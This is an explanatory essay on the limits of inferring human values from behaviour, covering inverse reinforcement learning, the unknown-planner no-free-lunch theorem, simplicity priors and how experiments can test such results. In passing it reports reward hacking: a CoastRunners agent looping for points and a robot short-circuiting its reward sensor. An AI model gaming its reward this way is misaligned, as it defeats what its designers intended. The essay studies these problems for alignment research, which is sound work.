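# How to empirically test impossibility theorems about learning human values

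## Learning what people value from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what a person wants from what they do. A learner, either a researcher or a program, observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function, which assigns each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem to machine learning. Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Both fields start from records of behaviour that do not include the reward itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives as examples the job offers workers accept, the coupons shoppers redeem, the treatments physicians choose and the manoeuvres of expert helicopter pilots.

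Several theorems limit what anyone can learn about people's values from records of their behavior. Distinguishing the harmless limits from the severe ones requires a few terms.

### Cake or fruit

Suppose Mara eats lunch every day in a canteen with two desserts, chocolate cake and fruit. The situations she can be in, called states, are standing at the counter, having an alert afternoon and having a sluggish afternoon. At the counter she has two actions, taking cake and taking fruit. Cake leads to a sluggish afternoon and fruit to an alert one. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the rule for which state each action leads to. Mara's policy is the rule that determines what she does in each state. Both "always take fruit at the counter" and "take fruit three days in four" are policies.

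In this example, Mara's reward function assigns 3 to eating cake, 2 to eating fruit, −4 to a sluggish afternoon and 0 to an alert one. Later rewards usually count for less, so they are multiplied by a discount factor, which here is one half. Cake is then worth 3 + ½ × (−4) = 1 in total and fruit is worth 2 + ½ × 0 = 2, so fruit is the better choice by her own reward function.

If Mara takes cake anyway, she loses 2 − 1 = 1. This loss is her regret, which is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy in use, both measured by the true reward function. Regret is also the natural way to score a learner. A learner could get all of Mara's numbers wrong and still cause her no regret if it recommends fruit.

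### Demonstrations and comparisons

The learner can get its data in two main ways. It can watch Mara choose at the counter. Her choices are then called demonstrations, and she is the demonstrator. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations. The learner can also describe two whole days to Mara, one with cake and a sluggish afternoon and one with fruit and an alert afternoon, and ask which she prefers.

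Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a neural network, the reward model, to give the chosen answers higher scores. They then train the language model on those scores. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats comparisons and other behaviour as different functions of the same hidden reward. That seems right, because choosing an answer is also behaviour, and a tired or hurried rater can choose badly.

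### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

A learner could copy the policy without inferring a reward function, as imitation learning does. If Mara takes cake every day, a machine that copies her will order cake every day, whether or not the cake does her any good.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) say that learning the reward function is worth the extra trouble when the machine has to do better than the human, when it has to work in a new environment, or when people need to understand what it is aiming at. Ng and Russell had made a similar case, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

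*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields, describes a robotics experiment that illustrates the point about new environments. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method that only matched the demonstrated behaviour, but it could learn to crawl with a method that separated out a reward that carries over to new environments. Economists want reward functions for much the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a cut would do. A model of what car buyers want at least lets economists estimate the effect.

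Writing the reward function by hand, the other obvious shortcut, has gone wrong even in simple settings. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained on a hand-written reward never finished the course because it found a bug that let it score highly by crashing around in circles.

Rawat and Rust describe how a team working on Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. This improvement is weak evidence that the team recovered what drivers want. Skalse and Abate point out that when the goal is imitation, the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's true intentions as long as it helps with imitation. The match becomes crucial when the goal is to learn the intentions themselves, which is where the impossibility theorems matter.

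### The planner

Some process of deciding turns what Mara wants into what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this process the planner, and they define it as a map that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases, forgetfulness and short-sightedness. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a planner-reward pair, which is one candidate explanation of the behaviour.

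The simplest assumption is a perfect planner, which always finds the best policy. Hardly anyone believes this of people, so most methods add noise. A Boltzmann-rational person picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities given by

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person in state s. Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, which for Mara is 2 for fruit and 1 for cake. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to perfection.

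With β = 1, Mara takes fruit with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73 percent. With β = 4, the probability is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴), or about 98 percent. The odds in favour of fruit are exp(β × 1) in both cases, because the gap in value between the desserts is 1. A learner that is given only the 98 percent can therefore work out the product of β and the gap, but not either one separately. Mara could be careful and mildly in favour of fruit (β = 4, gap 1), or careless and strongly in favour of it (β = 1, gap 4).

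The usual way of fitting a reward model to comparisons relies on the same formula, with two answers in place of two desserts.

Economists and machine-learning researchers interpret the noise differently. In the economists' version, Mara makes no mistakes but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a bruise on today's apple. In the machine-learning version, she chooses partly at random. Kang proves that the two versions produce exactly the same data when their scales match, for a close relative of the Boltzmann formula in which the person also allows for noise in later choices. But Mara could need correcting only in the machine-learning version, because in the other she makes no mistakes.

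Mistakes can also be systematic rather than random. Suppose Mara's planner is short-sighted and ignores the afternoon. She compares 3 for cake with 2 for fruit and takes cake every day. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will treat each slice as evidence that cake is better for her overall. After a month, it will assign a very high probability to this false conclusion. Its model of her is misspecified, which means it does not match how she acts. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification in practically every real application, since a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science.

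People seem to behave in ways that make the planner matter. In *Heart and Mind in Conflict* (1999), Shiv and Fedorikhin asked people to hold a number in memory while choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Those who had to remember seven digits chose cake more often than those who had to remember two. These choices fit two explanations. The more natural one is that remembering seven digits interfered with people's decisions without changing what they wanted. The other is that cake is worth more to people while they are remembering seven digits, which a reward function can represent by including memory load in the state. Memory load has also had inconsistent effects on other tasks, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of anyone's planner.

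### Three sources of ambiguity

More than one explanation can fit even unlimited data, for three separate reasons that differ greatly in importance.

Rescaling is the harmless kind of ambiguity. Mara's best policy stays the same if every number in her reward function doubles, or if every state gives her an extra 5. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in dollars or cents: rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also include constant reward functions in this category. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so no observation of optimal behaviour can ever rule it out. They therefore don't require the learner to identify a person's reward function when the true one is constant.

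Too few environments are a more serious problem. Say that Mara plans well and takes fruit. The learner works out, correctly, that the cake day is worth less to her than the fruit day. It cannot work out why. Under her true reward function cake is worth 3 and the sluggish afternoon −4. Under another, cake is worth only 1 and the sluggish afternoon 0. Both make the cake day worth 1 in total, and both fit everything she will ever do in this canteen. The general recipe for building such rivals is to pick any function Φ of the state and set

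r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states that may come next. Here Φ is 4 for the sluggish afternoon and 0 elsewhere. In effect the recipe moves reward between now and later without changing which action is best.

The two reward functions imply different choices once the environment changes. Suppose the canteen introduces a cake that leaves people alert. Under the true reward function, Mara now chooses cake (3, against 2 for fruit), while under the rival she still chooses fruit (2, against 1 for cake). Observing one lunch with the new cake is enough to tell the two apart. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to choose any environments can remove all ambiguity of this kind, and that the number of environments it needs is small, growing only logarithmically. Their proof assumes that the person behaves optimally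 in every environment.

Without that assumption, there is a third source of ambiguity, the unknown planner. If Mara takes the ordinary cake, she may plan well and prefer the cake day, or she may have the reward function above and ignore her afternoons when planning. Offering her the new cake does not distinguish these cases, because she takes it in both. Other environments might, but the learner would still have to deal with all the other possible planners, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing behaviour in more environments need not resolve this ambiguity. The ambiguity can also be very harmful, because a learner that settles on the wrong pair may serve Mara cake for years, wrongly concluding that this is good for her.

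In statistics, a quantity is called identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set of candidates. If we assume that Mara plans well in the original canteen, her ranking of the fruit day above the cake day is identifiable, but her reward function is only partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate stress that whether this is a problem depends on what the learner will do with the answer. Fruit is the best choice in the old canteen under every remaining candidate, so the ambiguity doesn't matter there, but it can matter once the new cake arrives.

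Partial identifiability and misspecification are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. A learner with exactly the right model of Mara can still be left with many candidates for what she values, which is partial identifiability. Misspecification means the model itself is wrong, and a wrong model can narrow the candidates to a single false one.

### What an impossibility theorem is

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method can succeed at a given task under stated premises. It covers even methods nobody has invented yet, regardless of how much computing power they use. Kang clearly sets out the simple idea behind many of the arguments about learning rewards. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same data, no procedure that works from those data alone can tell which is the true one. The proof must also show that such pairs exist and, in the more worrying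 theorems, that the two functions differ enough to cause high regret.

Changing one premise can turn an impossibility into a possibility. Suppose, as in a well-known example from economics, that the learner knows how noisy Mara's choices are and also knows the true reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. Say it knows that fruit is worth 2, an alert afternoon 0 and a sluggish one −4. If β = 1 and Mara chooses fruit on 73 percent of days, the learner can infer that the cake day is worth 1 less than the fruit day. The cake itself must then be worth 3, which resolves the ambiguity between immediate and later rewards.

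Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", which is the more useful description for anyone who wants to know what Mara values. If the learner had set the value of the sluggish afternoon to 0, it would have set the value of the cake to 1 and matched her choices in the old canteen perfectly. It would then have predicted that she would usually pass up the new cake, when in fact she would usually take it.

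## The no-free-lunch theorem for an unknown planner

In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of value learning without the practical obstacles, which he called the "easy goal inference problem". The learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open.

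More data usually helps by making a model more accurate, but even a perfect model of Mara's behaviour only lets a machine copy her. To do better than her, the machine needs to know which of her choices are mistakes, and the lookup table doesn't mark them. Christiano therefore argued that the model of a person's errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted they would work for designing a city or running a company.

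Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this worry as several theorems and a conjecture. They too give the learner complete knowledge of the person's policy and the environment, so it would learn nothing more by watching for longer. The policy assigns one action to each state, and a planner can be any function from reward functions to policies. They call a planner-reward pair compatible with a policy if the planner maps the reward function to that policy, and the learner has to choose among the compatible pairs.

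### Any reward function fits any behaviour

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Suppose someone proposes that Mara, who takes cake every day, wants above all to avoid sugar. Under the theorem, there is a planner that makes this goal fit her behavior: it takes cake regardless of what she wants. This explanation is absurd, but it never wrongly predicts what she will do.

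A companion result is that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. Behaviour therefore rules out only planners that could never produce it. For example, if a person passes up fruit, that rules out a planner that always takes fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial, and they are. The result follows from allowing the planner to be anything. Computer scientists call results of this sort no-free-lunch theorems, because they show that no method can promise to do well without some assumption about the problem. Probability theory shows where the assumption has to go. To weigh one reward function against another, a learner needs to know how probable Mara's behaviour is under each:

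P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The formula has no value until someone supplies P(p), the weight of each planner before any observation of Mara.

### Half of the worst possible regret

Not knowing Mara's reward function would do little harm if some cautious policy did well under all the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. That paper is about machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. If the signal can be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether that score is an error or the shower really is the best place in the house. It could bake cakes instead, but the reward for baking might be the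 faulty one.

The proof pairs every reward function with its mirror image. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, and the mirror image of a reward r is 1 − r. A matching change in how the signal goes wrong makes the robot's observations identical in both worlds, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the highest total available in the original world and m the lowest. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the robot's regrets are

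original: M − G  
mirror: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the robot does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. In the world where the gap between M and m is widest, M − m is the largest regret any policy could have. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the largest possible regret.

Mara's mirror image is a person with all her numbers negated. Mara's reward function assigns 1 to the cake day and 2 to the fruit day, and the negated function assigns them −1 and −2. A machine that serves fruit has a regret of 0 under Mara's reward function and 1 under the negated one, while a machine that serves cake has regrets of 1 and 0. A machine that chooses by coin toss each day has an average regret of ½ under both, and no policy has a lower worst-case average regret.

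Armstrong and Mindermann write that without assumptions about rationality, attempts to optimise a person's reward are "essentially futile". That claim is stronger than the bound, which concerns guarantees. A learner that assumes Mara plans fairly well might serve her perfectly, but it can't show from her behaviour that it will.

Everitt and colleagues called their own result unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. In the published reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) accepted, one reviewer thought the no-free-lunch part added little to the earlier theorem, since the planner simply takes the place of the faulty signal. The reviewer advised emphasising the paper's results on simplicity instead.

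### Degenerate pairs

Simplicity is the obvious next thing to try. Scientists faced with many theories that fit the data usually prefer a simple one, and a planner that takes cake regardless looks like a contrivance that this preference ought to weed out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't. They start by building three pairs that fit any given policy π perfectly and reveal nothing sensible about what the person wants, which makes them degenerate:

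- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function. Its partner is the reward function that is 0 everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner, written R_π, gives 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is −R_π.

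A fourth construction starts from any compatible pair, including the correct one. The negative of a planner p treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so −p(R) = p(−R). Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, because −p(−R) = p(R).

Mara's short-sighted planner, which has her taking cake every day, is the greedy planner. The sensible pair combines this planner with her true reward function, which gives 3 for cake, 2 for fruit, −4 for a sluggish afternoon and 0 for an alert one. Under R_π, taking cake is worth 1 and taking fruit is worth 0. Each afternoon is worth 1 because she takes the only action available. With the discount factor of one half, the cake day is worth 1.5 and the fruit day 0.5.

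| Pair | Cake day | Fruit day | Dessert that maximises this reward | Mara's true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | 2 | fruit | 0 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | either | 0 or 1 |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 1.5 | 0.5 | cake | 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | −1.5 | −0.5 | fruit | 0 |
| Sensible pair with signs reversed | −1 | −2 | cake | 1 |

All five pairs predict cake every day. In the sign-reversed pair, Mara dislikes both desserts, dislikes cake more, loves feeling sluggish in the afternoon, and always picks the dessert she likes less. The anti-greedy pair's reward, −R_π, favors fruit only by luck, because there are two desserts and Mara is choosing the wrong one. If the canteen added a stale bun that she never took, −R_π would rate the bun and the fruit equally.

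### What a simplicity prior can do

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a full description of an object. A simplicity prior weights each explanation by 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four operations that turn one compatible pair into another. Three run the pair to get the policy and then build one of the degenerate pairs from it, and the fourth negates both the planner and the reward. A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these operations increases a pair's complexity by more than c bits. In ordinary languages each operation takes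 a few lines of code, so c is tiny compared with the length of any program that could reproduce a person's behaviour.

Proposition 7 then follows quickly. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with Mara's policy, whatever it may be. Running it gives the policy, and a few more lines give the indifferent pair, so

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c.

The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three lie within c bits of the minimum. Proposition 8 similarly shows that a pair and its negative differ in complexity by at most c, because reversing the signs twice restores the original. All these pairs predict Mara's behaviour perfectly, so even observing a thousand more lunches wouldn't change the odds between them.

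How much this establishes depends on c. Thirty bits is a tiny part of a program that describes a person, but in a simplicity prior it amounts to odds of a billion to one. (A NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint about an earlier version of the paper, in which the results weakened exponentially as a similar constant grew, with no upper limit on that constant.) If the sensible pair is the shortest way of producing Mara's behaviour, the degenerate pairs have to contain it plus a few lines of wrapping, and a learner that picks the shortest explanation will get the right answer. If the sensible pair is thousands of bits longer than the shortest program for her policy, the prior will overwhelmingly favour the degenerate pairs. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with both cases.

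A simplicity prior has trouble with reversed signs even in the favourable case. An instruction to take the smallest number is about as short as one to take the largest. Mara's rewards, written out as 3, 2, −4 and 0, contain one minus sign, while their negatives contain two. In a language that uses eight bits for each character, the prior favours the right answer by about 256 to 1, but only because the negatives take one more character to write. The same prior would favour the wrong answer for someone whose rewards were mostly negative.

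Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs. These don't rule out the indifferent pair, because running it takes no longer than running the policy. The greedy pair has to run the policy once for every available action, unless its planner can read the reward function's source code and avoid the repetition. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

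### The unproved half

Conjecture 9 is that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the complexity of the sensible pair is not close to the minimum. The claim that Occam's razor would lead a learner to a degenerate pair depends on this conjecture.

An earlier version of the paper presented it as a theorem. The proof used a function that records, for every state, how far the person's action falls short of the best immediate reward available:

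B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a open to the person. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 everywhere. For the anti-greedy pair it is −1 wherever there is a choice. For the sensible pair of a real person it should be complicated, because people sometimes give up a pleasure now for the sake of later and sometimes fail to. A program for the sensible pair determines both the policy and B. If B adds much information to the policy, that program must be considerably longer than the shortest program for the policy alone. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than the policy, so they would be simpler.

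The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mainly on the "if" premise. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper assumed this premise without justification, but later found the authors' explanation convincing. The published paper presents the premise as a conjecture with informal support.

A chess program shows how the assumption could fail. Suppose the program searches a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula. A table of its policy, with one move for every possible position, would be impossibly large, but the program is short. The shortest description of the policy is probably close to the program itself, with the search as planner and the scoring formula as reward function. Anyone who has that program can compute its shortfalls in every position, so B adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The sensible pair therefore contains more information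 than the policy but is hardly more complex.

Christiano thought that people are not like the chess program. He described human decisions as the product of a "complicated mess" of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If he is right, the shortest description of Mara's behaviour would consist of those processes and might not include wants or mistakes. Labelling parts of that description as wants would then take additional bits. A simulated demonstrator programmed with a planner and a reward function resembles the chess program, so a learner's success with such a demonstrator is poor evidence against Conjecture 9.

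Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that if there were a short route from behaviour to what people want, someone might have found it by now. Philosophers have proposed procedures such as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, but these procedures remain vague and disputed. Economists have an explicit method, revealed preference, but it assumes that people choose rationally. These past attempts are only modest evidence, because short laws of physics went undiscovered for most of human history and there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that produces a given output.

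The conjecture could also be true and still fairly easy to get around. If a page of instructions, about 20,000 bits of plain text, correctly turned any person's policy into the sensible pair, that pair would be at most about 20,000 bits more complex than the simplest one. A simplicity prior would give the sensible pair practically no weight, yet a person could write the page.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something of this kind. They call an assumption normative if it lets a learner choose between pairs of planner and reward that produce the same policy. Their example is a spelling bee contestant who says a wrong letter, swears, blushes and looks down. A learner could assume that signs of shame are evidence of what the contestant wanted, but it would need further assumptions to rule out that the contestant's goal in life is to avoid blushing.

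People disagree about how many such assumptions would be enough, and neither side has given a number. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal account of the same argument, drew the objection that a few obvious constraints would rule out the silly pairs. One reader gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. This rules out the sign-reversed reward function only if we already assume that people would rather not be stabbed, which is a normative assumption. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that many others are simpler than the right one. He thought that adding examples until only the right one was left would amount to writing it by hand.

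### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of the is-ought problem. David Hume observed that factual statements alone never entail statements about what ought to be. In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

The comparison is imperfect. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) distinguishes what people in fact value from what is right, and holds that observation can establish only the former. Mara's liking for cake is a fact about her, so failing to recover it from her choices looks more like the ordinary difficulty of inferring a hidden cause from its effects than like Hume's problem. In one way, Theorem 1 sets a stricter limit on observation than the 2019 paper does, since it implies that observed behaviour can't establish even what people in fact value unless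 the observer adds assumptions.

Hume's problem seems to return when we call a choice a mistake. Mara takes cake and has a bad afternoon. Perhaps she chose badly, or perhaps she cares more about dessert than about her afternoon. Calling it a mistake arguably holds her to a standard of good choice that isn't part of her behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the same point in machine-learning terms, arguing that value learning must be at least "semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labelled examples.

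*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further. It argues that assuming a normative framework and using data to fill in the details only moves the gap, since even assuming that values take the form of a utility function is a normative commitment. This is logically correct, but it gives little reason to stop, because every method has to assume something. It matters more for what experiments can achieve. If what Mara wants is a hidden fact, another kind of evidence might reveal it. But if it depends partly on a standard of good choice, an experiment can find out which standard Mara or other people accept without being able to show that it is the correct one.

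### Premises that a test could bear on

The theorem holds even when the learner knows Mara's policy perfectly, so an experiment that supplies only a month of her lunches can't undermine it. The policy also includes what she would say if someone asked whether she regretted the cake, because speaking is behaviour too. Interviewing her therefore doesn't get around Theorem 1 without an assumption about when to believe her.

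The assumption of an unrestricted set of planners is much more open to challenge. Nobody thinks that a human planner could be any function, and a true restriction can make a large difference to what can be inferred. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning to act well in their environment. They model such a person either as "no-regret", meaning that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero, or as someone whose choices converge on those of a Boltzmann-rational agent. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward function and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. If Mara were a no-regret learner, years of eating cake would be evidence that cake is good for her. Experimenters can measure whether people improve in this way, and at which tasks.

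Not every restriction is enough, though. Everitt and colleagues then assume that the reward signal is correct in some known set of safe states and wrong in only a limited number of others. All their positive results use this assumption, but they also prove that under it, a learner that uses Bayes' rule to decide which signals to trust can still suffer nearly the maximum regret. For people, the counterpart of the safe states would be a set of situations in which the learner knows that people don't make mistakes.

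The choice of language affects the simplicity results but not Theorem 1. Researchers can estimate c for a given language by writing out the four operations. Conjecture 9 is harder to check because nobody can compute the shortest program for a person's behaviour in any language.

The remaining premise is that behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate what other evidence could add with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show which one she has. One version estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, while the other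 estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

Sometimes a learner can know an agent's complete algorithm and still be unable to tell what the agent wants. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider operates a switch, and then presses a second button until the outsider operates it again. At least three readings fit this algorithm. The agent may want to press the first button, with the switch acting as a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

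## What an experiment can test once a theorem is proved

An experiment can't overturn a proof, and by Bayes' rule, no amount of observation will reveal which of Mara's possible planner-reward pairs is the true one.

### Why better predictions don't settle it

Take two explanations of why Mara eats cake every day. According to A, she ignores her afternoons and would be better off with fruit. According to B, she plans well and prefers the cake day. If D stands for the lunches observed so far, then

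P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

The left side is the odds between the two explanations after the observations, and the first ratio on the right is the odds before them. The last ratio compares how well each explanation predicted the lunches. Both predicted cake every time, so this ratio equals 1 and the odds don't change. If one learner starts with odds of 90 to 10 for A and another starts with 10 to 90, they will still have those odds after a thousand lunches, and no number of further lunches like these will bring them closer.

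Observation can strongly favour one explanation over another when the two predict different behaviour. If A had given cake a 60 percent chance each day and B had given it 50 percent, and Mara took cake on 600 days out of 1,000, the data would favour A by a factor of over 500 million. But a sign-reversed pair predicts behaviour exactly as well as the original, so predicting behaviour well is no evidence that the inferred reward is right.

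Selecting a model for predictive accuracy can even favour the wrong reward. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but minor errors about how the person pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99 percent. They accept that understanding the goal might help to predict finer details of the person's behaviour, but they are wary of counting on this. According to linguistic theory, tree-structured models of sentences should have predicted text best, but simpler models that treated text as a chain of words did better.

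A learner's beliefs about the reward can still change as data arrive. Suppose it thinks that cake days and fruit days are equally likely to be better for Mara, and independently gives a 10 percent chance that she is short-sighted, in which case she takes cake either way. Once it learns that she always takes cake, the probability that cake days are better for her rises from 50 to 91 percent. If it had put the chance of short-sightedness at 90 percent, the probability would have risen only to 53 percent. The learner found out her policy from the lunches, but its prior had already determined what that policy would imply about her reward. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sums up this limit with the saying "there is no Bayesian free lunch". Gustafson's *Concluding thoughts* gives the general rule that if the probability of the data doesn't depend on some quantity, the data don't change that quantity's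 distribution given all the other quantities.

A cleverer experiment might make the explanations differ. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a person bidding for chocolate in an auction that rewards honest bids. Just before each bid, an announcer mentions either 60 or 0. The person bids €50 or €30 for milk chocolate, which the announcer calls "sweet", and €40 or €20 for dark, which the announcer calls "sour". Six explanations fit these bids, including the following:

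- The person prefers milk chocolate, and irrelevant numbers pull the bids up or down by €10.
- The person prefers milk chocolate, has no bias, and gets €10 worth of enjoyment from naming a price close to a number they have just heard.
- The person prefers dark chocolate and is swayed by the numbers, but the word "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and the word "sour" takes €10 off.

An experimenter could let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching it might pick 0, so they can enjoy matching it with a low bid, while someone with the bias might pick their honest valuation or a random number. But this interpretation assumes that bidders want to keep their money, and that they either know about the bias or think the number is irrelevant. Without those assumptions, someone who argues that the bidder enjoys matching the number can explain the new choices too by adding another odd preference.

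Philosophers of science have long argued about ties of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a reply by Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that new instruments may let scientists distinguish theories that make the same predictions today. A brain scan might distinguish two explanations of Mara that agree about everything she does, once someone has worked out which brain activity counts as wanting something.

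### Four things left to test

Experiments can still show whether a theorem's premises hold for real people, how much is lost in typical cases, whether a particular added assumption makes it possible to recover people's values, and whether a working algorithm fails in the way the theorem allows.

The most familiar experiments test a theorem's premises. Suppose a theorem assumes that people make mistakes equally often in all circumstances. An experimenter could offer 200 nurses a choice between €5 and €6, before and after a night shift. If they take the smaller sum 2 percent of the time before the shift and 15 percent after it, the premise is false for them, assuming they all want the extra euro. If an impossibility theorem relies on this premise, its proof doesn't apply to these nurses, although another proof might. If a theorem relies on it to guarantee that values can be recovered, the guarantee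 no longer holds for them. It therefore matters which of the two models studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues better describes people who are still learning.

The typical loss can differ from the worst one. Suppose a machine serves desserts to a thousand simulated diners, and its regret averages 3 percent of the maximum but exceeds 50 percent for four of them. The worst-case bound holds, even though regret is low for nearly all the diners.

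Research on algorithmic fairness offers a precedent. One theorem in that field applies to programs that, for example, flag pupils at risk of failing a year. It concerns three measures: the share of failing pupils that the program misses, the share of passing pupils that it wrongly flags, and the share of flagged pupils who do fail. Two groups of pupils can't match on all three unless the program is perfect or the groups fail at the same rate. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied what happens if the measures need only be nearly equal. Suppose half of one group and 40 percent of the other fail, and in both groups the program misses 20 percent of failing pupils and 80 percent of its flags are correct. It must then wrongly flag 20 percent of passing pupils in the first group and 13 percent in the second. If 77 percent of flags are correct in the second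 group, the share of its passing pupils wrongly flagged rises to 16 percent, and the two groups are within five points of each other on all three measures. Bell and colleagues found large sets of such nearly fair models on five real datasets.

The regret bound for an unknown planner is harder to avoid. A learner that only needs to be nearly right could still lose half the maximum. The loss will usually be smaller only if the worst cases are rare, and estimating how rare they are requires an assumption about what people tend to want, which the simulation of a thousand diners already includes.

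An added assumption is easiest to test when it is stated in advance. For example, a learner might assume that people order sensibly a week ahead even if they are short-sighted at the counter. Suppose it picks the right dessert for 52 of 100 simulated diners when it sees only their choices at the counter, and for 94 when it also sees their advance orders and makes this assumption. The assumption is then strong enough for the learner to pick correctly for most diners who satisfy it, but the simulation doesn't test whether real diners do.

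Such an assumption can be short even when the reward it picks out is complicated. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a rule that searches an agent's source code for a part that turns histories into numbers and a part that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the rule can confirm that the agent works this way, it returns the first part as the reward function. Otherwise it returns zero. The rule works for many programs far longer than itself, but it would return zero for a human brain.

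Finally, a failure that a theorem allows may be rare in an actual algorithm. A learner that starts its search from a nearly rational planner might never reach the sign-reversed pair. An experimenter could run the learner a hundred times on records of diners like Mara and count how often it ends up there.

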